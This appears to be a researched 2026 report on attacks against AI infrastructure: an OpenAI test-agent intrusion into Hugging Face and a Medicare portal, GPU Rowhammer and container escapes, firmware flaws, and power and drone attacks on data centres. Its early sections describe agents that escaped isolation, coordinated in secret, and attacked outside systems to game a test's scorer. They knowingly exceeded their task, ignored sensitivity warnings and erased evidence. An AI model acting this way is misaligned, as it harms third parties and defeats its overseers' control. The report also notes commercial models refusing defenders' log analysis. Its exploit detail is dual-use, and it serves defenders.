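OpenAI's announcement says that its security team discovered the activity internally, but the August report says that OpenAI connected its models to the break-in only after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed warning signs weeks earlier. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that it did not need to stop.

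### What the agents were trying to get

Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reaches a slightly different conclusion. Two staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

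OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had an impossible task. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could pass without a real solution. Copying the answers seems to have been a less important goal.

Investigators rarely get such direct evidence of an intruder's aim. With Volt Typhoon, they had to infer it from the intruders' behaviour. But METR's evidence has limits, because its investigators used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse most of the material. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes. The disagreement over answers or scoring matters little here, because in both accounts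 the intruding agents were looking for information that would help them pass a test.

They used much the same methods as human intruders who have very different aims, so an intruder's methods are weak evidence of its motive. They stole credentials, hid commands in ordinary web traffic, moved laterally, read source code and tried to erase evidence. If OpenAI had never come forward, an analyst could reasonably have suspected espionage, because there was no ransom demand. The draft code change might also have looked like preparation for a supply-chain attack.

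The choice of data was a better clue to the motive. All five customer datasets seemed to concern tests of hacking skill, and a blackmailer would have had little reason to single those out. But a competitor trying to improve its own model's scores might have taken the same files.

The lack of damage is harder to interpret. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a co-author of Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud system as a dry run, which checks whether a command would work without carrying it out. An intruder trying to avoid damage might do this, but so might a saboteur preparing an attack. The security company AuthMind points out that Hugging Face's permissions blocked every attempt to change its cloud systems, so Hugging Face's defences were part of the reason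 the damage was limited.

Forlini also suggests that the models did not know they were hacking, but METR's transcripts contradict this. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected it to help the group. According to Swarm traces, they also ignored a warning that the data they were taking was sensitive. An agent can therefore do things it has identified as wrong without wishing to harm the victim.

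The case does not fit the motives usually recorded in breach databases, and it is unclear how the law applies to it. Schneier asks why OpenAI has not faced charges under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

### The Medicare portal and other cases

A few weeks earlier, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent had broken into a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

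Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reports by the Guardian and TechCrunch, says the agent found a way to run instructions on the server without a password through a public reporting page. The agent reached four government systems in all. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had obtained individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

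Hugging Face detected its intruder within days, but Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old training and test activity because of the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff there read the email the next day but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

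The reported task again suggests that the agent was looking for information to complete its work, although from the outside the same traces could look like an attempt to steal health data. There is much less public evidence than in the Hugging Face case, and no comparable set of transcripts shows how the agent reasoned.

Other companies' agents have done similar things. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) mentions a disclosure by Anthropic that three Claude models had entered three organisations' live systems during badly configured security tests. Some of their techniques were as simple as exploiting weak passwords. METR has recorded dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

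### When AI models refuse to help the victim

Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and then to study it. Its investigators first sent the attack logs to commercial models, but the providers' safety systems blocked many of the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the safety systems could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

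The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. They ran it on Hugging Face's own servers, so the logs and the stolen credentials in them stayed within the company. Hugging Face says AI let it finish the analysis in hours rather than the days it would normally take. It advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

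This was an obstacle, but it did not cause the break-in or make an investigation impossible. In the SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, an account of a panel of security experts, Rob T. Lee of SANS says the AI-assisted team rebuilt the sequence of events in about a day, which once took three or four days. He recommends keeping a downloadable model in reserve, but notes that investigators can still use the older methods.

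Providers still have reason to keep their safeguards, because an attacker could pretend to be a victim and ask a model to explain or repair malicious code. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safety measures. Instead of removing safeguards, providers could give vetted security teams broader access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack, but a company would have to arrange access in advance for it to help during the first hours of an incident.

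### Ordinary flaws or a new kind of attacker

Some security experts think the AI has received too much attention. TechFinitive's *Hugging Face attack isn't an AI wake-up call* quotes Florian Roth, head of research at Nextron Systems, who blames weak isolation and excessive privileges. dyb's personal blog post *everyone took the wrong lesson from the hugging face breach* similarly argues that the pipeline ran untrusted code by design, and that credentials were arranged so that compromising one worker gave access to much more.

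The record supports this view of how the attack spread. If the shared tool's account had not had full administrator rights, the agents would have lost their easiest route into other clusters. A hijacked worker also should not have been able to reach the VPN key or a key for creating login tokens. Companies can fix such faults without buying AI defences.

Joshua Wright, another member of the SANS panel, found no new techniques in the attack and rated the agents well below the best human hackers. The agents sometimes repeated the same action over and over. Still, OpenAI reports that they discovered several previously unknown software flaws.

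The number of attempts also mattered. Hugging Face says that AI agents can test more routes and replace failed ones faster than earlier attackers could. Delinea argues that no single weakness explains the breach, and that finding a combination that works now takes little effort. A human team might have given up after thousands of failures. Nobody has tested whether the agents would have found another way through if Hugging Face had fixed the main faults. The many failed actions suggest, however, that its existing controls blocked many attempts.

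The experts also disagree about what the incident shows about AI models. Ciaran Martin, also on the SANS panel, said that the model had not gone rogue and called the incident a failure of testing and containment. Containment did fail, but the transcripts show agents knowingly going beyond their task, and better containment would not change that. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the case a major warning shot in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

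Defenders have much the same work to do under either reading. Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected the intrusion, but according to noze, the alerts had too low a priority and nobody connected them while the attack was spreading. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes, including at weekends.

The SANS panel recommends stronger barriers around a company's most important systems and fake credentials that raise an alarm when used. The fake credentials work against both people and AI agents, even if the defender does not recognise the attack method. They could become more important if attackers become harder to detect. Lee points out that nobody had told OpenAI's agents to avoid detection, and that a criminal or spy using similar agents probably would.

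## Laboratory attacks on GPUs, firmware and shared clusters

In the known cases, intruders mostly relied on open servers, known flaws and stolen keys. Researchers have shown that attackers could also strike at a lower level, through the memory chips on a GPU, the software that separates customers on a shared machine, or the firmware beneath the operating system. As far as is publicly known, most of these attacks have happened only in the laboratory, but real attackers have exploited a flaw in server management firmware.

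### Flipping bits in GPU memory

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. Opening a row to read it makes a little charge leak from nearby rows. The chip restores all the charges every few hundredths of a second, but a program that opens the same row many thousands of times in between can drain a neighbouring cell enough to change its value. Researchers call this Rowhammer. It lets a program change data it has no permission to access.

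*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), from the University of Toronto, demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card. The researchers tested NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. Its memory chips have a defence that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows, but it can track only 16 rows at a time in each section, or bank, of the chip. The researchers got past it by cycling through 17 or more rows. They had to open a row at least 12,300 times between refreshes to flip a bit, and they found eight bits they could flip in the four banks they tested.

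One flipped bit can ruin a model. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, in which five bits, the exponent, set the scale. Changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶:

- Before: 0.01
- After: 0.01 × 65,536 = about 655

Lin and colleagues tried four of the bit flips on five image-recognition models. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit, which made a weight so large that it overwhelmed the rest of the calculation, and accuracy fell from as much as 80% to roughly 0.1%. The other two hit less important bits and had almost no effect. The attacker cannot choose which weight to hit, but eight attempts were enough on average, which would take about five minutes at the speed of these tests.

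The attack assumes that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU and that error correction is off. It also relies on memory-management software that immediately reuses freed memory, so the attacker can free the vulnerable spot just before the victim loads a model. NVIDIA's method of splitting a GPU into separate instances prevents this, because each customer gets different memory banks.

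An operator would probably notice such a large loss of accuracy and could repair the model by reloading it from its file, since the flip changes only the copy in memory. Subtler damage is possible in principle. The Toronto group cites other research in which flipping at most 25 chosen bits overrode a language model's safety training.

### From flipped bits to control of the machine

In 2026 researchers went from damaging data to taking over the computer. A GPU's memory also holds page tables, which list the memory locations each program may use. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to place one of the attacker's page tables on a vulnerable bit. Flipping that bit redirects an entry in the table to another page table, which the attacker can then edit to get access to all of the GPU's memory.

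On an A6000, the researchers used this access to copy another program's encryption keys and a language model's weights. They also altered a single instruction in NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations, and the accuracy of models using the library fell to as low as 0%. Checking only the models' weights would not have revealed the change.

The next step was to get from the GPU to the rest of the computer. Many servers have an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. But the GPU must still exchange messages with its driver, which runs with the operating system's full privileges. The driver did not check some of these messages properly, so an attacker who controlled the GPU could use them to gain administrator rights even with the IOMMU on. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes two attacks by other teams, GDDRHammer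 and GeForge, that also took over the host computer but needed the IOMMU to be off.

Any user who can run an ordinary program on the GPU could use these attacks to become the machine's administrator, even if no other customer is using that GPU. This is a problem for universities and companies that let many people submit jobs. Lin and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA keep page tables away from users' data and have the driver check everything it receives from the GPU. They told NVIDIA about the attack in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its security notice.

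### What error correction costs and where it fails

GPUBreach, like GPUHammer, assumes that the card's error-correcting code (ECC) is off. ECC stores extra check bits with the data so the card can repair small errors. After GPUHammer, NVIDIA urged customers to turn it on, according to The Hacker News (2025). ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes, and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer tests. The lost memory and speed probably explain why the Toronto group found two cloud companies renting out such cards with ECC off by default.

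The group then showed that ECC is not enough. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that earlier attacks had opened decoy rows, which only distract the memory's defence, about as often as the rows next to the target. Their own attack opened the target's neighbours far more often by spreading out the repeated reads, which the GPU would otherwise have merged into one, and timing them to avoid the defence. With ECC off, this produced about 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four types of card.

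| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000, ECC off | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host, ECC on |

Each team ran its own tests, so small differences between the counts mean little. The jump to GPUThor is far too large to come from differences in testing.

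More flips matter because ECC on these cards can repair only one wrong bit in each 16-byte block. If two bits are wrong, ECC detects the error but can't repair it, and the card stops every program and needs a reset. Three wrong bits can look like a single error in a different place, in which case the card flips a fourth bit that was correct and continues with bad data.

With ECC on, Lin and colleagues attacked four banks of an A6000 and caused 94 double errors and one triple error. Double errors occurred about once an hour, which would keep a cloud machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day if each recovery took 18 minutes. The triple error gave them administrator rights on the host, even with the IOMMU on. Some double errors allowed this too, but only with the IOMMU off, because the attacker has about 10 milliseconds before the card stops. Finding suitable bits took four days, and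 the attack then took less than two minutes.

The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three types of card from a cloud company that did not offer the option. They also tested only one card of each type, and cards can differ. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it reports that the takeover works on all four types with ECC on. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls the attack "partially effective" and this kind of attack largely theoretical. That seems fair for most operators, but too dismissive for those who share an A6000 with strangers.

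Large training clusters mostly use a different kind of memory, HBM. The Toronto group has found no bit flips on the HBM cards it tested, including the A100, or on several newer workstation and server cards. The Next Web considers the A100 an open question because it has the same class of error correction, but an attacker would first have to flip bits in its memory, which nobody in these studies managed to do. HBM may still be vulnerable to a different pattern of reads.

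No driver update can fully fix the problem in cards already sold. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, NVIDIA's August 2026 advice is to use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares a GPU. NVIDIA's notice has no CVE number, so a scanner that relies on CVE lists will probably not report the problem. Monitoring also has gaps, because the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and a triple error does not show up as a failure.

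None of these publications describes a Rowhammer attack on a GPU outside a laboratory. That could change, because the Toronto group planned to publish the GPUThor code on 15 November 2026. A criminal who only wants free computing power does not need the code, since a program that can run the attack can already use the GPU. It would be more useful to someone who wants another customer's model or control of the whole machine.

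### Escapes from containers on shared GPU machines

Escaping from a container is an easier way to reach other customers. All the containers on a machine share its operating system's kernel. When a container that uses a GPU starts, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects it to the GPU and its drivers, using administrator rights on the host. A mistake at this stage can give the container those rights.

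AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a 2024 flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132. The toolkit checked a resource and then used it a moment later, and a specially made container could exploit the gap to reach the host's files. The flaw affected version 1.16.1 and earlier in their default configuration, but not setups that connected the GPU through the Container Device Interface.

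The 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was simpler to exploit. Researchers at Wiz discovered it, named it NVIDIAScape and traced it to how the toolkit handled hooks, small programs that run at set points in a container's life. One hook ran with the host's privileges but accepted settings from the container, so a customer could make it load their own code with three lines in the file that defines a container. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and NVIDIA fixed it in July 2025.

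A customer who escapes their container becomes the host's administrator. The attacker can then read or alter the data and models of everyone else on the machine, because the host controls every container's files and memory (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker needs no flaw in the other customers' software, and those customers cannot fix the problem themselves. SecurityWeek reports that the risk is greatest at AI cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs.

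Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. Strangers could probably have exploited it in far fewer, since many companies run only their own containers. Those companies would be at risk mainly if they ran a malicious container from somebody else, for example after a supply-chain attack.

A third flaw followed in 2026, again exploitable in the time between checking a resource and using it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54722 · Nvidia · Container Toolkit+1* (2026) gives it a severity of 8.5 and rates it as hard to exploit, because the attacker has to get the timing right. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists version 1.19.1 as the fix. OffSeq, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, lists no fixed version, so an operator who checked only its database could wrongly conclude that no fix was available.

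OffSeq had found no reports of attackers using the 2026 flaw by mid-November. CISA recorded no known exploitation of the 2025 flaw in a July 2025 assessment reproduced by GCVE, another vulnerability database. Intruders have escaped from containers in other ways. JadePuffer used a container's access to Docker's control channel, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face started a container with control of its host. In both cases the containers had more access than they needed, so the intruders did not have to exploit the toolkit.

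Operators can install the fixes, but these can take a long time to reach every system. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260216175* (2026) records that SUSE, a Linux company, was still sending out a fix for the 2024 flaw in February 2026. Operators can also give each customer a separate virtual machine, which has its own operating system. A customer who escaped would then control only that virtual machine and would need a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach anyone else. Giving each customer a whole physical server is safer still, but leaves more GPUs idle.

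### Unsafe code in model servers

A flaw in a model server can let in someone who has no account on the machine. In August 2025, Wiz described such a case in Triton, NVIDIA's model server. An overly detailed error message revealed the name of a private area of memory. Triton also lets users share memory with the server to speed up large requests, and it accepted the private name without checking that the area belonged to the user. By combining these two flaws with a third, an outsider could run code on the server.

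An attacker in that position could steal the models, change their answers or move further into the network. Wiz knew of no real attacks using the flaws when it published them, and NVIDIA had already fixed them in version 25.07. *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026), from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, lists further vulnerabilities in versions before 26.05, so operators have to keep updating.

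Another flaw spread because developers copied code. A large model often runs as several processes, sometimes on different machines, that exchange messages. Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for building on its models, read these messages with pickle, the Python format that can carry instructions as well as data. Anyone who could send one of these messages could therefore run code on the server. Meta fixed the flaw in 2024.

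In November 2025, Oligo Security reported the same unsafe pattern in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server, SGLang and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. One SGLang file included a note that its developers had adapted it from vLLM. NVIDIA and Modular had fixed their versions by then, and vLLM had moved to a newer engine without the problem. Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable, and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

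Each copy needs its own fix, and users of one project get no warning from a CVE entry for another. These connections are supposed to be internal, so an attacker normally has to be inside the network already, unless the operator has left the port open to the internet. But in a cluster, someone who controls one machine could use the flaw to take over the others running the same model. Developers can remove the flaw by using a message format that holds only data.

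Updated software can also still contain old, unsafe code. Smith and Ingram give the example of Keras, a library for building models. Keras added a safe mode that blocks code hidden in model files, but to stay compatible, it still opened files from older versions with the old code. An attacker could therefore get around the protection by supplying a file in the old format.

There are too many known flaws for a small team to track easily. Yang and colleagues at Tencent built a free scanner with more than 1,400 rules for over 75 AI programs. Some of its findings rest only on a program's version number, so these matches do not prove that an attacker could exploit the server.

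### The management controller under the operating system

Many server brands use MegaRAC, made by the American firmware company AMI, to run their baseboard management controllers. These are small separate computers for remote administration. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, with the maximum severity score of 10.

The flaw was in the login check. The controller accepts some requests from its host server without a password, and an attacker could make a request look as if it came from that server, then create an administrator account. Eclypsium warned that the attacker could then install malicious firmware, restart the server endlessly or damage its components. The attack only required network access to the controller, so a separate management network with strict access rules would have blocked most outsiders.

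In June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. It was the first flaw in a management controller on the list. CISA did not say who the attackers were, how many servers they had entered or what they wanted, and it did not identify any AI company as a victim. The listing therefore shows that someone has exploited the flaw, but not that attackers' aims have changed.

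AMI released a fix when Eclypsium disclosed the flaw. Each server maker then had to build the fix into its own firmware, and operators had to install it on every machine, usually with some downtime. AI servers have had similar problems before. In January 2024, NVIDIA published a high-severity security bulletin for the management controllers of its BlueField network cards and a critical one for its DGX H100 and A100 servers.

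### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Chip makers sell confidential computing as protection against a compromised host, and even against the machine's owner. The processor encrypts a customer's data in memory, so an administrator or an intruder who controls the host sees only scrambled data. The hardware also produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that the customer's program is running with this protection. The customer checks the attestation before sending a model or private data.

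In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on this arrangement: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the motherboard. TEE.fail, the most recent, works on the DDR5 memory in current servers and uses equipment that costs less than $1,000. Its interposer records the encrypted data as it travels to and from memory.

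The processor always encrypts the same value at the same address in the same way, so an observer who cannot read the data directly can still see when a value repeats. TEE.fail recovered the secret key behind Intel's attestations by watching the processor make signatures. With such a key, a dishonest cloud company could forge an attestation for an unprotected machine. TEE.fail also showed how to undermine the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs, which depends partly on the processor beside them.

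To use TEE.fail, an attacker has to open the server, install the device and have administrator rights on the machine. A technician might be able to do this, as might a supplier who handles the server before delivery or a government that can order a data centre to cooperate. Most of the criminals in the earlier cases could not, because they never go near their victims' hardware. The researchers knew of no real-world use of the attack when they published it.

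Intel, AMD and NVIDIA replied that their products do not guarantee protection against physical attacks, as their documents state, and Intel and AMD planned no fix. Encryption that gives a different result each time it encrypts the same data would take extra memory and slow the machine. But customers who want protection from a machine's owner have to worry about physical attacks, because the owner can normally open the case. In practice the guarantee covers only attacks made through software, so these customers still have to trust the people with access to the building.

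## Attacks on data-centre power, cooling and buildings

Researchers studying power and cooling for AI servers have found building controls that can be reached from the internet, and have used a few graphics chips to disturb a small power system. Drones, however, caused the worst damage to data centres in 2026.

### What the building's controllers do

Small computers called controllers run the machinery of a data centre. Some adjust the chillers, fans and pumps that carry heat away from the servers, and others manage the power. If the grid fails, the batteries of an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keep the servers running until the generators start.

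*An Invisible Attack Surface*, a study by TrendAI, which sells security monitoring for such equipment, describes what an intruder could do with these controllers. Switching off the cooling could make servers overheat within minutes and then shut down or suffer permanent damage. An intruder could also set off false fire alarms, or change the controllers' passwords to keep staff from intervening.

Many controllers accept commands from anyone who can connect to them. BACnet and Modbus, two common protocols for this equipment, have no login or encryption because they were designed when engineers assumed the network would be private. Facilities staff often connect the controllers to a separate business internet line so that maintenance firms can log in remotely, which leaves the chillers outside the firewall that protects the servers.

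Attackers have already used this weakness outside data centres. FrostyGoop, a malicious program discovered in 2024, sends Modbus commands to industrial equipment. Attackers used it to disrupt heating in more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, during freezing weather. TrendAI cites no case of intruders stopping a data centre this way.

### What "near a data centre" proves

TrendAI searched Shodan's index for control equipment within one kilometre of 1,063 US data centres. After removing likely decoys and false matches from an initial 73,847 records, it counted 6,300 devices. These came from only 3,991 IP addresses, so it may have counted some machines more than once.

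The devices' proximity to data centres is less certain than their number. Shodan places an IP address where the internet provider registered it, which is often a point in the city centre. It placed about 92% of the devices at just 15 such points, including 925 at one. A controller that seems to be next to a data centre could be in an office block on the other side of the city.

TrendAI acknowledges that it cannot place the devices in particular buildings, but says this strengthens its main finding because the devices are in the same cities as the data centres. Being in the same city doesn't strengthen the finding, because someone who wants to stop a particular data centre gains little from controlling the air conditioning of an unrelated office. Sixteen of the devices are better evidence because they were made by Vertiv and Liebert, which specialise in power and cooling equipment for data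 centres, though some of these might belong to a company's own server room.

The same problem affects TrendAI's comparison by age. TrendAI found exposed devices near 13.1% of the data centres with permits since 2021 but only 4.9% of those from before 2010, and suggests that the rush to build for AI may be the reason. But a data centre counts as exposed if it lies within a kilometre of a point where a provider registered its addresses. Only 100 of the 1,063 sites did. The difference could therefore come from where companies have built recently rather than how carefully they set up the controls.

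Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) supports these doubts. It counts about 134,000 exposed industrial control systems worldwide, roughly 70% of them on consumer and mobile networks. Mobile addresses are often registered to the telecom company, so researchers may be unable to find and warn the equipment's owner.

There is good evidence that thousands of American buildings expose their controls to the internet, but the evidence on how many of them are data centres is weak. An operator can check whether its own site is exposed by searching for its addresses. TrendAI advises taking controllers off the public internet, putting remote access behind a VPN and changing default passwords. Companies that rent space in a shared data centre usually have no say over the cooling, so they would have to ask the landlord to take these steps or require them in the lease.

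### Disturbing the power supply with rented chips

An attacker might also disturb a data centre's power without access to any controller. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026), a paper from Zhejiang University in China, describes how an ordinary cloud customer could do it. A GPU draws much more electricity when it is busy than when it is idle, so the attacker rents many GPUs and makes them switch together between hard work and near-idleness thousands of times a second. The attacker can write a program to do this or build the switching into an apparently normal training job, which is harder to detect.

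In the researchers' measurements, the power draw of one NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre chip, swung by up to 215 watts. If every chip switches at the same time, the swings add up:

- 1,000 chips × 215 watts = 215 kilowatts
- 10,000 chips × 215 watts = 2.15 megawatts
- 100,000 chips × 215 watts = 21.5 megawatts

The timing of the chips' work matters as much as the number of chips, because total power draw hardly changes if half of them work while the other half rest. At 2,000 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 500 microseconds. Ji and colleagues estimate that timing errors of around 100 microseconds would weaken the attack by about 20%, which the attacker could offset by renting more chips.

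Server power supplies can make such a disturbance worse because they draw nearly the same power when the voltage changes. Current equals power divided by voltage, so equipment that needs 1,000 watts draws 4.4 amperes at 225 volts and 5.1 amperes at 195 volts. When the voltage drops, the equipment draws more current, which pulls the voltage down further. Ji and colleagues confirmed that power stays nearly constant on a cluster of about 100 GPUs, where changing the voltage by more than 10% changed the power by about 1%.

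Solar power can add to the problem. Solar panels and batteries feed the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. Inverters lack the heavy spinning rotors that help steady the grid in conventional power stations. Their control circuits can also amplify disturbances at certain frequencies, as the researchers found when they tested one inverter.

### What the Bit2Watt tests showed

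The most dramatic results come from simulations. The main one modelled 1,000 GPUs in a local power system with a total load of one megawatt, where inverters supplied 90% of the electricity. The attack raised the current's distortion, a measure of how far it departs from a smooth wave, to 46.8%, compared with a recommended limit of 13%. The damping ratio, which describes how quickly a disturbance dies away, fell from 0.46 with 200 GPUs under attack to −0.27 with 1,000. A negative ratio means the disturbance grows.

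Ji and colleagues assumed perfect timing and present the simulation as a worst case, but it may be more extreme than a real attack could be. Their formula for the load lets the power draw of the 1,000 GPUs swing by 400 kilowatts, from 250 down to −150. Real GPUs cannot send power back to the grid, and the swing the researchers measured on the same GPU model, the RTX 3090, would add up to only 204 to 265 kilowatts. If they ran the simulation with the formula as printed, the results probably overstate the danger.

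The hardware test was much smaller, with six GPUs in a system with a total demand of about eight kilowatts, of which simulated solar panels supplied about 40%. The computers' power supplies absorbed most of the fastest swings. But the UPS turned part of the disturbance into slower distortions that reached the grid side, and the ripple in its internal voltage rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the suggested limit. This confirms that the effect can pass through real equipment, though the researchers do not report any failures.

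They also simulated a large European grid, where a local disturbance equal to 2% of the grid's total load cut off 1,238 power lines in 13 stages and left about 81% of demand without electricity. On a grid of that size, 2% would be several gigawatts, far more than an ordinary customer's rented chips could draw. The simulation shows what might follow a very large shock, but it doesn't show that rented chips could cause one.

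A real event in July 2024 gives firmer evidence that data centres can unsettle a grid. A transmission fault in Virginia, not caused by an attack, made many data centres switch to their own backup power almost at once, which suddenly removed a very large load from the grid. Data centres use about a quarter of Virginia's electricity, so they can turn a local fault into a regional problem.

An attacker would find it easier to harm the data centre than the grid. Distorted current heats power equipment and can trigger its safety switches. If the current doubles, a typical protective relay cuts the power within about two seconds, which would also stop other customers' work. Ji and colleagues give rental prices of up to $2.99 an hour per GPU, so 1,000 GPUs would cost less than $3,000 an hour. Getting them all supplied by the same power equipment would be harder, although cloud schedulers often place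 one customer's chips close together.

The paper also describes using the power swings to secretly send out data. A program on the GPU switched between two speeds to represent ones and zeros, and a nearby antenna picked up the electrical noise. At the test's rate of 100 bits a second, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take under three seconds, while sending the weights of Kimi K3 would take almost 4,000 years.

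Ji and colleagues propose defending against the attack by looking for jobs that switch many chips on and off together, and by installing batteries, supercapacitors and filters to absorb the power swings. Ordinary monitoring is too slow to detect the attack reliably. The rack-level meters in their comparison took one reading a second, during which an attack could go through thousands of cycles. Sensors on the power lines worked much better. The paper gives no costs, but operators may buy some of the equipment anyway because normal training also makes power demand jump. For that reason, Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA have already proposed smoothing the chips' power use and storing energy in the racks.

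### Drone strikes in the Gulf and Russia

In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. In September, AWS concluded that it could not restore data and other resources that customers had kept at two of the sites and nowhere else. Most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or data they could still reach. AWS's statements concern cloud customers in general, so the effect on AI work is unclear.

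Seven months later, Ukrainian drones attacked three of the six data centres of Yandex, a Russian company that offers search, taxis, payments and cloud computing. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026), which gives no details of the damage in Ukraine. The first strike caused a fire at Sasovo on the night of 7–8 October and shut the site down, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026). Drones damaged part of the Kaluga site on 9 October and shut down the Vladimir site that weekend.

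After the first strike, Yandex moved work to its other sites, which were running normally, but warned that customers might not be able to start new cloud resources. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) also describes a drop in the network's connectivity to about 70% of its usual level. After the third strike, Yandex called its remaining infrastructure unstable. Email, payments and taxi bookings failed for many users, including some in Central Asia. Services that other companies ran on Yandex's cloud also stopped, including news sites and an app that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar.

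Yandex needed three weeks to restore the key functions of all its services (Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов*, 2026). In November it said 2.84% of its cloud customers' data was lost for good (Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data*, 2026). These customers had no backups on the platform. Those who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing (Открытые системы's *Yandex Cloud не сможет восстановить около 3% клиентских данных*, 2026). By 2 December the company had restored access to 99.99% of the files in its consumer storage service (Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы*, 2026).

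The attacked sites also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which it uses to train language models. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI because the machines contain A100 chips that Russia would struggle to replace. Ten days later, Yandex said that the supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, where they would soon start work (Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы* (2026)). If that is true, the strikes interrupted training on them for at least two weeks but did not prevent it from resuming. Yandex is the only source for this so far, and it has an obvious interest in reassuring customers and investors. It also suspended its financial forecast for 2026 (The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026)).

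### What drones and hackers have done

| Attack | Means | Immediate effect | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS in the Gulf, March 2026 | Drones | Damage to three data centres | Customers' data kept only at two of the sites |
| Yandex, October 2026 | Drones | Two data centres shut down, a third damaged | 2.84% of cloud customers' data, plus equipment |
| Lviv, Ukraine | Malicious software | Disrupted heating in over 600 apartment buildings | Not reported |
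| Smaller Polish heating plant, December 2025 | Hacking | A stopped turbine and water treatment system | None for customers |
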